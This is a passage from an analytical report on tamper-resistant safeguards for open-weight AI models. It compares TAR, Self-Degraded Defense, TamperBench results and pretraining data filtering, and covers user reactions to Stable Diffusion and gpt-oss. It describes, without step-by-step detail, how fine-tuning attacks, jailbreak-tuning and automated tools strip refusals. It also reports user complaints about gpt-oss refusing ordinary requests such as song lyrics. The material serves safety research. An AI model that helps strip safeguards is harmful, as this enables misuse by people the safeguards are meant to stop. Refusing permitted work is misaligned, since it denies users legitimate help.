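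Tamirisa and colleagues also corrected their durability claim, from thousands of fine-tuning steps in the August 2024 version of the paper to "hundreds" in the final version of February 2025. Other researchers had found that resistance at 1,000 steps depended on how the attacker's data were shuffled. The team traced its better results to a software bug that overrode its random settings and made the test attacks reuse data orderings from training. With the bug fixed, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and variable by 1,000. Later tests also found safeguards that failed without any fine-tuning.

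### Models that degrade when misused

Another approach lets the attacker fine-tune the model but tries to make the result useless. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) proposed one version, Self-Degraded Defense, in *SDD*. They paired thousands of harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, so that a request for help with cyberbullying might receive a short passage about J.K. Rowling. A program checked each pair and replaced any answer that looked relevant to the request. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with ordinary fine-tuning, which is much simpler than TAR.

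Training a model to answer harmful requests makes harmful answers more likely and the model's existing answers less likely. Normally the existing answer is a refusal, and the attacker loses nothing by suppressing it. SDD defends the model by making the existing answer a piece of good writing, so the attack should suppress the model's ability to write well. Chen and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument, though it assumes a heavily simplified language model.

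They tested SDD on Llama2-7b-chat, an older Meta model with 7 billion parameters:

| | MMLU | OpenBookQA (elementary science) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| With SDD | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| With SDD, after benign fine-tuning | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| With SDD, after malicious fine-tuning | 29.3 | 13.8 |

SDD caused almost no loss of capability, and malicious fine-tuning severely damaged the protected model. After training on 100 harmful examples, none of the protected model's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with 80 percent of the original model's. SDD was less effective on the plain Llama2-7b, which has not been trained as a chatbot, and 18 percent of that model's answers still received the highest harm rating after the same attack.

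Chen and colleagues conclude that users with good intentions will not notice SDD, but they tested benign fine-tuning on only one dataset, ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They also compared the fine-tuned SDD model with the original model before fine-tuning, so, as with TAR, we don't know how much the safeguard impairs fine-tuning.

The larger problem is that SDD cannot detect a user's intent. According to the researchers, the damage comes from suppressing the model's existing answers to harmful requests, which an innocent user might also do. A content moderation company might fine-tune a model on threats and abuse so that it can classify them. A safety team might replace the irrelevant answers with clear refusals, which would also make the existing answers less likely. Nobody has shown that either project would ruin the model, but both are much closer to harmful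 fine-tuning than training on ShareGPT is. Chen and colleagues offer a variant that states a refusal before giving the irrelevant answer, which would reduce the need for the second project.

### TamperBench

Developers of these defences chose their own attacks and tests, which made their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Six of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered its internal representations while it was running.

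The researchers tried 40 settings, such as different learning rates, for each pairing of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that requirement, some attacks produced models that agreed to anything but were too impaired to be much help.

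Every model failed against at least one attack, with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests combined with a trick for bypassing refusals, was usually the most effective attack.

The defences differed more in how much they harmed capability and fine-tuning than in what they prevented. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The CTRL and T-Vaccine figures also cover Llama-3-8B without chatbot training.

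| Defence | MMLU-Pro score before any attack | Harmfulness after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.85 on average, 0.88 at worst |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.85 on average, 0.87 at worst |
| Booster | 0.14 lower than with no defence | within 0.04 of the undefended average |
| TAR (its developers' own model) | 0.18 | 0.76 at worst |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | 0.07 to 0.09 | at least 0.70 on average |

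CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the models' accuracy to roughly the level of guessing and still did not stop them from giving harmful answers. TAR modestly improved the worst case but lowered capability scores by 27 points out of 100. About 8 of those points were lost because the model ignored the required answer format, and the rest because its answers were wrong. The loss was much larger than the 10.6 points Tamirisa and colleagues reported on MMLU, perhaps because the damage shows up more on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

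SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This is strong evidence against SDD, because the comparison included only attacks that left the model's abilities mostly intact, which SDD is supposed to make impossible. A search through 40 settings found such attacks. However, Hossain and colleagues used newer models than Chen and colleagues did and kept the original paper's settings, so better-chosen settings might have helped SDD.

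They found some support for that possibility with other defences. Against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2 percent harmful data, careful tuning of Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Tuning also reduced Booster's capability loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14 points to 8. The tuned defences still failed against the full-strength attack. They may be more useful for protecting well-meaning users from accidentally weakening a model than for stopping someone determined to misuse it.

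Fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. Both scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in their families. The larger models had no special defences, so the experiment shows only that size alone offers no protection.

### Filtering the data before training

TamperBench covers defences meant to make a model refuse, whereas data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning a subject at all, which may plausibly last longer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long initial stage in which they learn from a very large body of text. Later training often hides that knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning can bring it back. If a model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it to the model.

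O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion came from a general web collection, and the last 50 billion, used in the annealing stage, contained more scientific and instructional material. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on versions with biological-threat material removed.

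The filtering had two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology. Any document containing fewer than two of these terms passed, which cleared about 92 percent of the pretraining documents with very little computation. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples selected which of the remaining documents to discard.

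The researchers focused on two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4 percent of pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier on the annealing data, where it removed 5.0 percent of documents. To keep the amount of scientific text similar, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier.

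| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, without seeing the options | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strong filter lowered the average capability score by half a point, and the weak filter raised it. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain came from one reading test, LAMBADA, on which the weakly filtered model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one, so the higher average doesn't show that weak filtering improves a model. On the other three tests, the unfiltered model averaged 59.0 and the weakly filtered model 59.2. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU might be real, and could partly reflect the biology questions in that test.

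Filtering also took little computation. The most thorough version, which applied both stages to all the data, added 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training. The filtering ran for about a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 processors. The weak filter added 0.61 percent.

### How long filtering lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text missing from the filtered models' training data, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

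Ten thousand steps still takes little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. If renting each processor costs a few dollars an hour, the whole attack costs around a hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material might require more expertise. But the researchers do not know how good an attacker's data would have to be, and the attack would be much cheaper for someone who found a suitable existing collection.

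The filtered models still answered questions about a biology paper well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied its abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. The same weakness lets a legitimate specialist, such as a vaccine researcher, recover some of what the filter removed by giving the model relevant papers, though the researcher has to find the papers and process longer prompts.

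The experiment has other limits. The models handled only text, weren't trained as chatbots and were not competitive with other models of their size, so the results may not carry over to a commercial product. The tests measured factual knowledge of biology, not the ability to carry out a laboratory project. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against general tendencies such as toxicity, because these don't depend on precise facts found in only a few documents.

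They did not measure how much the safeguard reduces the benefit of fine-tuning either. They showed that the safeguard survives harmless fine-tuning, but not that the user gets the full benefit of that fine-tuning. The loss is probably small for unrelated subjects, since nothing in the method trains the model to resist learning. It could be large for subjects close to the filtered one, because a company teaching the model legitimate virology would face much the same difficulty as an attacker.

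The filters were also very broad. O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to discard any document it scored above about 0.01 out of 1. Another version, with the cut-off raised to 0.5, removed 0.9 percent of pretraining documents, compared with 8.4 percent for the strong filter. So a classifier set to discard only likely threats would have kept almost nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed. Much of that text was presumably ordinary biology. A narrower filter would spare more of it, but would also let more dangerous material through.

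### Newer work and larger models

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) strengthened filtering by repeatedly interrupting pretraining on filtered text to make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medical knowledge as the test case. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring the model up to an unfiltered model's level as they would have needed after filtering alone. The suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as models grew. A developer that suppressed medical knowledge in a real product would lose many legitimate users.

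*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studies removing individual words or word fragments from training data instead of whole documents. This might spare more of the harmless text around a dangerous passage. In models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as the models got larger, according to the summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

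These trends are encouraging, but commercial models can be hundreds of times larger. OpenAI's filtering of data for gpt-oss, the one much larger example mentioned earlier, did not work well. A larger model may pick up a subject from scattered traces that a small one would miss, or it may just need a better filter. The small experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

Some developers of specialised biological models have already accepted a loss of capability by filtering their training data. Evo 2, which learns from genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, which learns from proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some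 of its dual-use abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, though, nobody can say how much protection the filtering provided or how much it reduced the model's abilities.

### Who pays

The main approaches distribute their costs differently:

| | TAR | SDD | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Large loss of general ability | Little or no loss in its developers' tests | Little or no loss in small models |
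| Legitimate fine-tuners | Unknown, with a risk of damage if restricted material gets into their data | Unknown, with a possible risk when training on harmful requests | Probably little loss outside the filtered subject |
| Specialists | Lose knowledge of the restricted subject | May get irrelevant answers to borderline questions | Lose knowledge of the filtered subject, but can supply documents |
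| Developer | Hundreds of simulated attacks and continual testing | A short round of fine-tuning | Under 1 percent more computing, but must decide before pretraining |

TAR makes the model less capable for everyone who uses it, including the many people who will never fine-tune it or ask about pathogens. A developer would see the loss immediately in public rankings, where leading models are often only a few points apart. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, citing the amount of compute it needs, its delicacy and earlier findings that it damaged models' fluency. SDD gave almost no protection in TamperBench, though it appears to reduce capability very little compared with TAR.

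Filtering has the best combination of low cost and durability so far, at least for biology. Most customers would not notice the missing knowledge, which mainly affects a small group of scientists. That would change if developers filtered subjects with more commercial value. For example, programmers need to know about software vulnerabilities to write secure code, and programming is one of the main uses of language models. Removing that knowledge could make a model harder to sell, even if the filtering itself were cheap.

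Filtering is also harder to adjust afterward. TAR and SDD can be added to a finished model, but a developer that filters too much or too little may have to repeat part of its most expensive training run. Rathi and Radford suggest a partial remedy. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could teach a filtered model the missing material fairly efficiently, while an outsider would still find it expensive. They propose this for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a full version for trusted users. An open-weight developer could do something similar by publishing the filtered weights and keeping the full model on its own servers for vetted laboratories. Those laboratories would regain the knowledge but could not run the full model on their own machines.

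## What users did when open models were released with restrictions

Tests can measure what a safeguard takes away from users, but not how users respond. The best evidence of that comes from two releases whose restrictions users noticed. In 2022 Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users protested, and many stayed with an older version. In 2025 OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and trained it to refuse a wide range of requests. Users also complained about these restrictions, but the two gpt-oss models became the most downloaded open models of their size.

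### Accepting, removing or leaving

A user who dislikes a restriction in an open-weight model can accept it, remove it, or switch to another model. If a crime novelist's model refuses to describe a poisoning, for example, she can write the scene herself. She can also fine-tune the refusals away or, more easily, download a version that someone else has already fine-tuned this way. Or she can try another developer's model.

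The users who most dislike a model's refusals can remove them and keep using the model and its supporting software, so a removable safeguard drives away few users. They can also publish their modified versions, which gives the model more derivatives. If the safeguard is tamper-resistant, these users have to accept the restriction or switch to another model.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of a model's 1,000 users dislike its refusals. Sixty tolerate them, 30 remove them and 10 leave, so the developer loses 1 percent of its users. Making the refusals impossible to remove would raise the loss to 2.5 percent if half of those 30 left, and to 4 percent if they all did. The extra users lost by making a safeguard permanent therefore can't outnumber those who would have removed it, provided that the permanent version is no worse in other ways, but tamper-resistance training often does make it worse.

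Removing a safeguard also requires control of the weights, which customers of a hosted service don't have. Of the 529 models OpenRouter offered in October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one whose safety training had been removed. A few companies do sell access to such models, including Venice.ai, which commissioned its own (10a Labs, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). But most hosted users who dislike a refusal can only accept it or leave, so tamper resistance would change little for them. Developers already bear any losses that refusals cause in hosted use, where users switch most easily.

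### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that generate images from text. Stability AI released the first version in the summer of 2022 and version 2.0 that November. People had been using the earlier models to make pornography, pictures of celebrities and imitations of living artists, and version 2.0 was much less capable of producing any of them.

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion images from the web. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company first used a classifier to estimate the probability that each image was unsafe and removed those rated above 10 percent, a threshold the card calls conservative.

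Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim of removing sexually explicit ("not safe for work", or NSFW) content was to prevent images of child abuse. A model that can draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them, and the developer of an open model can't screen what people ask for. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes a message he wrote on the chat service Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model."

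Many users were angry about Stable Diffusion 2. On the model's Reddit forum, "a step back" and "a regression" were among the mildest comments, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. Creative Bloq quotes one user who thought users should decide for themselves whether to make explicit images, and another who complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money on Kickstarter for models without restrictions.

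Mostaque replied that users could put the missing content back by fine-tuning. He said it was hard to remove something from a trained model and much easier to add it, and he compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base to which the community could add its own toppings. In effect, he was telling his critics to undo the restriction rather than stop using the model. He could not have given this answer if Stability AI had made the model resistant to fine-tuning on explicit images.

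At the time, it was unclear how many users could follow his advice. The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that some of the changes would be expensive to reverse and that Stability AI, not its users, had more than 5,000 high-end processors. But adding a particular subject soon took little time or equipment. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that people could teach an image model to depict a specific person with about 20 photographs, a 24-gigabyte graphics card and 15 minutes of training. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, the researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. In a closer study of about 2,000 models made to depict real people, 96 percent targeted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of them had consented.

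### The filter and the text encoder

Besides filtering the images for version 2.0, Stability AI replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a written description into numbers that guide image generation. It switched from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had not disclosed, to OpenCLIP, which the non-profit LAION had trained on public data.

Much of the anger concerned the loss of artists' styles. Users had been adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to prompts to get dramatic scenes with dragons like those of Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, and this no longer worked. Mostaque said the company had not removed artists from the training images, and that the old encoder had learned many more of their names than the new one. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote, adding that anyone who wanted them would have to "fine-tune back in". The Algorithmic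 Bridge reports instead that Stability AI deleted artists' names from the image labels. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) supports the company's account but relies on what Mostaque told another news outlet, so it is not independent confirmation.

On December 7, within weeks of the first release, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a looser filter. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledged that the original filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training images, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," it wrote. Microsoft's model catalogue lists 55,000 further training steps at the old cut-off of 0.1, followed by 155,000 at 0.98. At the new setting, the filter discarded only images that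 the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe.

Stability AI's account of the changes can be summarised as follows:

| What version 2.0 did badly | Cause | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Data filter | Still filtered out |
| Ordinary pictures of people | False positives of the data filter | Better anatomy and hands |
| Celebrities and artists' styles | New text encoder | Many old prompts worked again |

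Version 2.1 kept the new encoder, so comparing it with version 2.0 gives some idea of the filter's own effect. Pictures of people improved when the company loosened the filter, which suggests the filter had made them worse. But the model also got better at imitating artists' styles, an ability the company had said was lost because of the encoder. The extra training probably accounts for part of both improvements.

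Data filtering noticeably damaged this image model, but it barely reduced a language model's general ability when O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from the training text. This is probably because people are among the most popular subjects for pictures, and the pornography filter also removed many harmless images of them, whereas few users of a language model ask about enhancing viruses. If a biology filter removed so much ordinary medicine that the model gave bad advice about colds, its developer could expect a similar protest.

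The episode supports the first two steps in the argument against unilateral adoption. The filter made the model worse at legitimate tasks, and users noticed immediately. Stability AI weakened the filter within weeks because they complained. It is less clear whether the company feared losing them to a competitor. The Algorithmic Bridge described Stable Diffusion as the only high-quality open model of its kind, so its closest rival was the company's own previous version.

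### Staying with version 1.5

Stability AI could not withdraw version 1.5, and more than two years later, in early 2025, it still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to Hawkins and colleagues. The only other Stable Diffusion model that came close was SDXL, released in July 2023, and together the two had about 5 million. *What Lurks Within* (2025) found that version 1.5 was also the most common starting point on Civitai for LoRAs, the small add-ons that most hobbyists use to fine-tune image models.

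These users did fine-tune, as Mostaque had suggested, but most of them fine-tuned the older model. They had little reason to spend time restoring the missing content to version 2.0 when version 1.5 still had it. The option to remove a restriction therefore keeps users only if removing it is less trouble than switching to another model. That is nearly always true of refusals in a language model, because someone else has usually removed them already, but it was less true of content that an image model had not learned.

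However, the filter was probably not the main reason users stayed with version 1.5. Version 2.1 had a much looser filter and still didn't replace it. The new encoder made old prompts less reliable, and add-ons for version 1.5 didn't work with it, so the longer users waited, the more they would lose by switching.

Justin Maier, who runs Civitai, told VentureBeat that Stability AI had filtered adult images out of SDXL's training data too, and that the model drew bodies worse as a result. SDXL still became one of the two most popular models in the family, so if he is right, filtering does not always drive users away. Users seem to have tolerated the restriction when the model had enough other advantages.

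Explicit images also made up less of the demand than one might expect from the protests. Hawkins and colleagues examined 10,991 Stable Diffusion derivatives and found that 3.7 percent had titles advertising sexual content. These models received 9.3 percent of the downloads on Hugging Face. The true figures are probably higher, because some uploaders disguise what their models are for. Even so, a filter that removed only explicit images would probably have annoyed far fewer people than one that also made portraits worse.

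### Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 on June 12, 2024, and users soon filled the Stable Diffusion Reddit forum with pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. Many blamed the filtering of training data. The company's research paper confirms that it removed explicit images before training, but nobody has established that this caused the errors. Stability AI did not respond to 404 Media's inquiry for its article *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*.

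Some users found that the model drew better bodies when they listed sexual terms among the things it should avoid. A lack of explicit training images does not obviously explain this, since a model that had never learned such content should gain little from an instruction to avoid it. The company had also lost many of the researchers behind the original Stable Diffusion, and Mostaque had stepped down as chief executive in March. That upheaval might have made the model worse, whatever the company did to its data.

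Maier was confident that safety measures were to blame, by which he meant measures to protect Stability AI from liability. He is not a neutral witness, since adult content is a large part of Civitai's appeal. But Civitai's reason for banning Stable Diffusion 3 on June 17 was the licence. Maier feared that Stability AI, or a later buyer of its rights, could demand fees for derivatives or have them taken down. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation company Invoke, objected that professionals would not own the models they fine-tuned.

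Civitai, Invoke and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, then formed the Open Model Initiative to promote openly licensed alternatives. In one sentence of their announcement, they complained about both restrictive licences and "compromised capabilities". Users who wanted to switch soon had an alternative in Flux, an open image model that Black Forest Labs released that August. By early 2025, its most popular version had more than a million downloads a month. Stable Diffusion 3 shows how quickly an open-weight developer can lose the goodwill of the people who build on its models. But the model's bad anatomy, its unpopular licence and a strong new competitor all appeared within about two months, so the case provides very little evidence of how much filtering hurts a developer.

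### What OpenAI built into gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b (about 117 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b (about 21 billion) on August 5, 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two kinds of safeguard in the weights. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially about hazardous biology, out of the training data using filters from GPT-4o. It then trained the models to refuse many kinds of request and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

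It acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away, and tried to find out how dangerous the result would be. Its staff played the part of an attacker with technical skill, a large computing budget and access to specialist data. They worked on the 120-billion-parameter model as follows:

1. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests.
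2. To make a version for biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it expert data relevant to biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
3. They and outside testers measured the abilities of the resulting models.

Neither version reached High, OpenAI's threshold for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The biology version was good at answering written questions about threats but fell short at finding faults in complex laboratory procedures. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

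OpenAI was testing what an attacker could do with the model after getting past its refusals, not how well it resisted tampering. It assumed the attacker would succeed, and had found the technique in the first step highly effective on earlier models. The result was reassuring because the model's abilities were limited. Data filtering may have contributed little to those limits, since Casper and colleagues count gpt-oss among its failures. OpenAI also found that other open models came close to the attacked version on most of the biological tests, so people seeking to misuse a model already had alternatives.

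### Complaints about refusals and missing knowledge

Early users of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complained about the refusals and how little the models knew. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their reactions. One man typed in the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to acknowledge the song. It suggested a series of wrong songs, apparently to avoid reproducing lyrics. Another user said the model offered little besides safety and good scores on science tests.

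The complaints about knowledge had some basis. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8 percent correctly without web access and gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. The smaller model gave a wrong answer 91 percent of the time. OpenAI attributed this to size, since smaller models can store fewer facts. But one commenter said that two rivals close in size to gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, scored between 10 and 12 percent, which would suggest that size is only part of the explanation.

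Users had other explanations for the models' thin knowledge. Some thought OpenAI had trained them mainly on machine-written text to avoid copyright disputes, while one suspected it of deliberately leaving out popular knowledge to protect ChatGPT from competition. Nobody has confirmed either theory. A filter aimed at hazardous biology can't explain why a model knows so little about films and music. The safeguards caused the unnecessary refusals, but probably not the thin knowledge that also made gpt-oss less useful.

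Other users were impressed. One programmer found gpt-oss-120b smarter than DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 in his own tests, and much faster and cheaper. Some of the bad first impressions arose because hosting companies had set the models up incorrectly. Håvard Ihle, who runs an independent test called WeirdML, scored gpt-oss-120b at 35.5 percent through OpenRouter's default host and 40.2 percent through another. On balance, thezvi guessed that people would not find much use for the models.

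### Why gpt-oss succeeded anyway

That guess turned out to be wrong. By May 23, 2026, the two models had been out for nine and a half months and had 106 million downloads between them. Lambert and Brand rank each one first in its size class:

| Size class | Most downloaded | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 billion parameters | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3 million | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 37.6 million |
| 100 to 250 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million | Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, 6.1 million |

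So a model can be extremely popular despite filtered training data, refusals that annoy people and a reputation for ignorance. The safeguards may still have reduced downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Nobody knows how many downloads the models would have had without them, and gpt-oss had several advantages that could have outweighed a substantial loss.

OpenAI's name was one reason people downloaded gpt-oss-120b. The company had not released an open language model for years, and many people would have tried this one regardless of its quality. On the Relative Adoption Metric, where a score of 1 matches the tenth-ranked model of similar size, it scored 19.2 after a week, when few people could have evaluated it thoroughly. Interest in a new open model typically fades after about six weeks, but gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, so most people downloading it by then must have had a better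 reason than the name.

Efficiency is probably a large part of that reason. gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion for each. OpenAI also released the weights in a compressed form, so the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. R1 was not a realistic alternative for a company with one good graphics processor, however few requests it refused. The gpt-oss models also came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

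The larger model had little competition of its own size. It has almost as many downloads as the next nine models in its class combined, and four of those nine are Mistral models from 2024. Its lead is therefore weaker evidence that users will tolerate safeguards, because many of them may have had no better model of that size to choose.

By contrast, gpt-oss-20b competes with popular models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, several of which had been available for a year longer. Users who disliked its refusals could choose many other models that run on similar hardware, yet it still came first in downloads by a wide margin. This is the best evidence from either company that ordinary safeguards need not lead to commercial failure. The evidence is weaker because unhappy users could also remove the refusals and keep the model.

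### Derivatives that remove refusals

Users could remove restrictions almost immediately. The commercial catalogue PromptLayer lists a version of gpt-oss-20b without refusals that dates from August 6, 2025, the day after the model's release, and has tens of thousands of downloads. Such modifications generally work as intended. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified language models and found that they complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models.

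It is unclear how many derivatives gpt-oss has, or what share of them were made to remove refusals. Lambert and Brand report that between May 2025 and March 2026, new derivatives not based on Qwen were mostly based on models from Meta, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and a long tail of smaller developers. They don't mention OpenAI, although its monthly downloads had passed those of Mistral's entire range by the spring. People apparently download gpt-oss to use it more often than to build on it.

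10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models that people had modified to remove the safeguards. It found 3,471 originals from January 2024 to early March 2026 and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. Western developers' models were the basis for 57 percent of the total, and Llama, Gemma and Mistral made up 84 percent of that Western group. Since gpt-oss shares the remaining 16 percent with all other Western models, it accounts for at most about 9 percent of the total (16 percent of 57 percent), and probably much less.

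By a rough estimate, about 3 percent of the models derived from Qwen exist to remove its refusals. Of the models 10a Labs found with safeguards removed, 38 percent were based on Chinese models, and 80 percent of those were based on Qwen, which comes to around 3,800 repositories (single entries on Hugging Face). Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in the same month. The two organisations used different definitions, and 10a Labs did not check the accuracy of its automated classifier, so the real share could easily be half or twice as high, but it would still be small.

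The share of users who want refusals removed could be much larger than the share of models with refusals removed, because one person can modify a model that thousands of others use. Sexual models made up 3.7 percent of Stable Diffusion's derivatives but 9.3 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, and something similar may be true of language models. Nobody can check directly because people run these models on their own computers (WYSU 2026).

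Many people who want a model without refusals are not obviously criminals. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use such models. It classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent of the programs. A developer that made its refusals permanent would therefore frustrate both people it wants to stop and people it wants to keep as users.

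Removing refusals is also becoming easier. An automated tool released in November 2025 removes them with a single command. People published about 89 new models without safeguards a month before its release, and about 338 a month in the months that followed. Ordinary refusals are therefore becoming less of an obstacle, both to unhappy customers and to people who want to misuse the models.

### If users could not remove the restriction

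Neither Stability AI nor OpenAI used tamper-resistance training. Their experience can show how users react to restrictions they can undo, but the effect of preventing users from undoing them has to be inferred.

Users would probably have reacted even worse to Stable Diffusion 2.0 if it had been tamper-resistant. They were furious even though they were free to fine-tune it. If they had been unable to restore what they missed, Mostaque would have had no answer for them, and more of them would presumably have gone back to version 1.5. However, some of the anger was about the encoder, and a narrower filter would have caused less anger.

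The figures on derivatives suggest that most gpt-oss users run the model as OpenAI released it. If so, a durable safeguard would inconvenience fewer gpt-oss users than Qwen users. Those who download a version without refusals would have to accept the refusals or stop using the model. They may be a small minority, but nobody has counted them.

How many people leave would also depend on which refusals the developer made permanent. Many ordinary users might want to discuss song lyrics or write about a murder, but very few need help with a pathogen. A developer could try to make only the most serious refusals tamper-resistant and let users remove the rest. This would give fewer users a reason to leave, provided that the training didn't make the model worse at everything else. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues aimed at one subject at a time, made models much worse at other tasks.

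## When adopting a safeguard alone is self-defeating

A developer deciding whether to make a safeguard durable must also consider what its rivals will do. A simple model of two competing developers helps show when adopting the safeguard alone makes sense. The model's numbers are only illustrative.

### Two developers sharing a market

Suppose two developers offer equally good open-weight models and split a market worth 100, so each earns 50. Either can add a durable safeguard, which costs 2 to build and makes its model somewhat worse. If both add it, their models are still equally good and they still split the market. If only one does, some of its users leave for the rival, and its share becomes:

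lone adopter's share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^x)

Here e is about 2.718, and x is users' sensitivity to quality multiplied by the quality lost. Economists call this a logit formula and often use it to model choices between similar products. The lone adopter keeps 50 percent of the market if x is 0, when users don't react, and 26.9 percent if x is 1.

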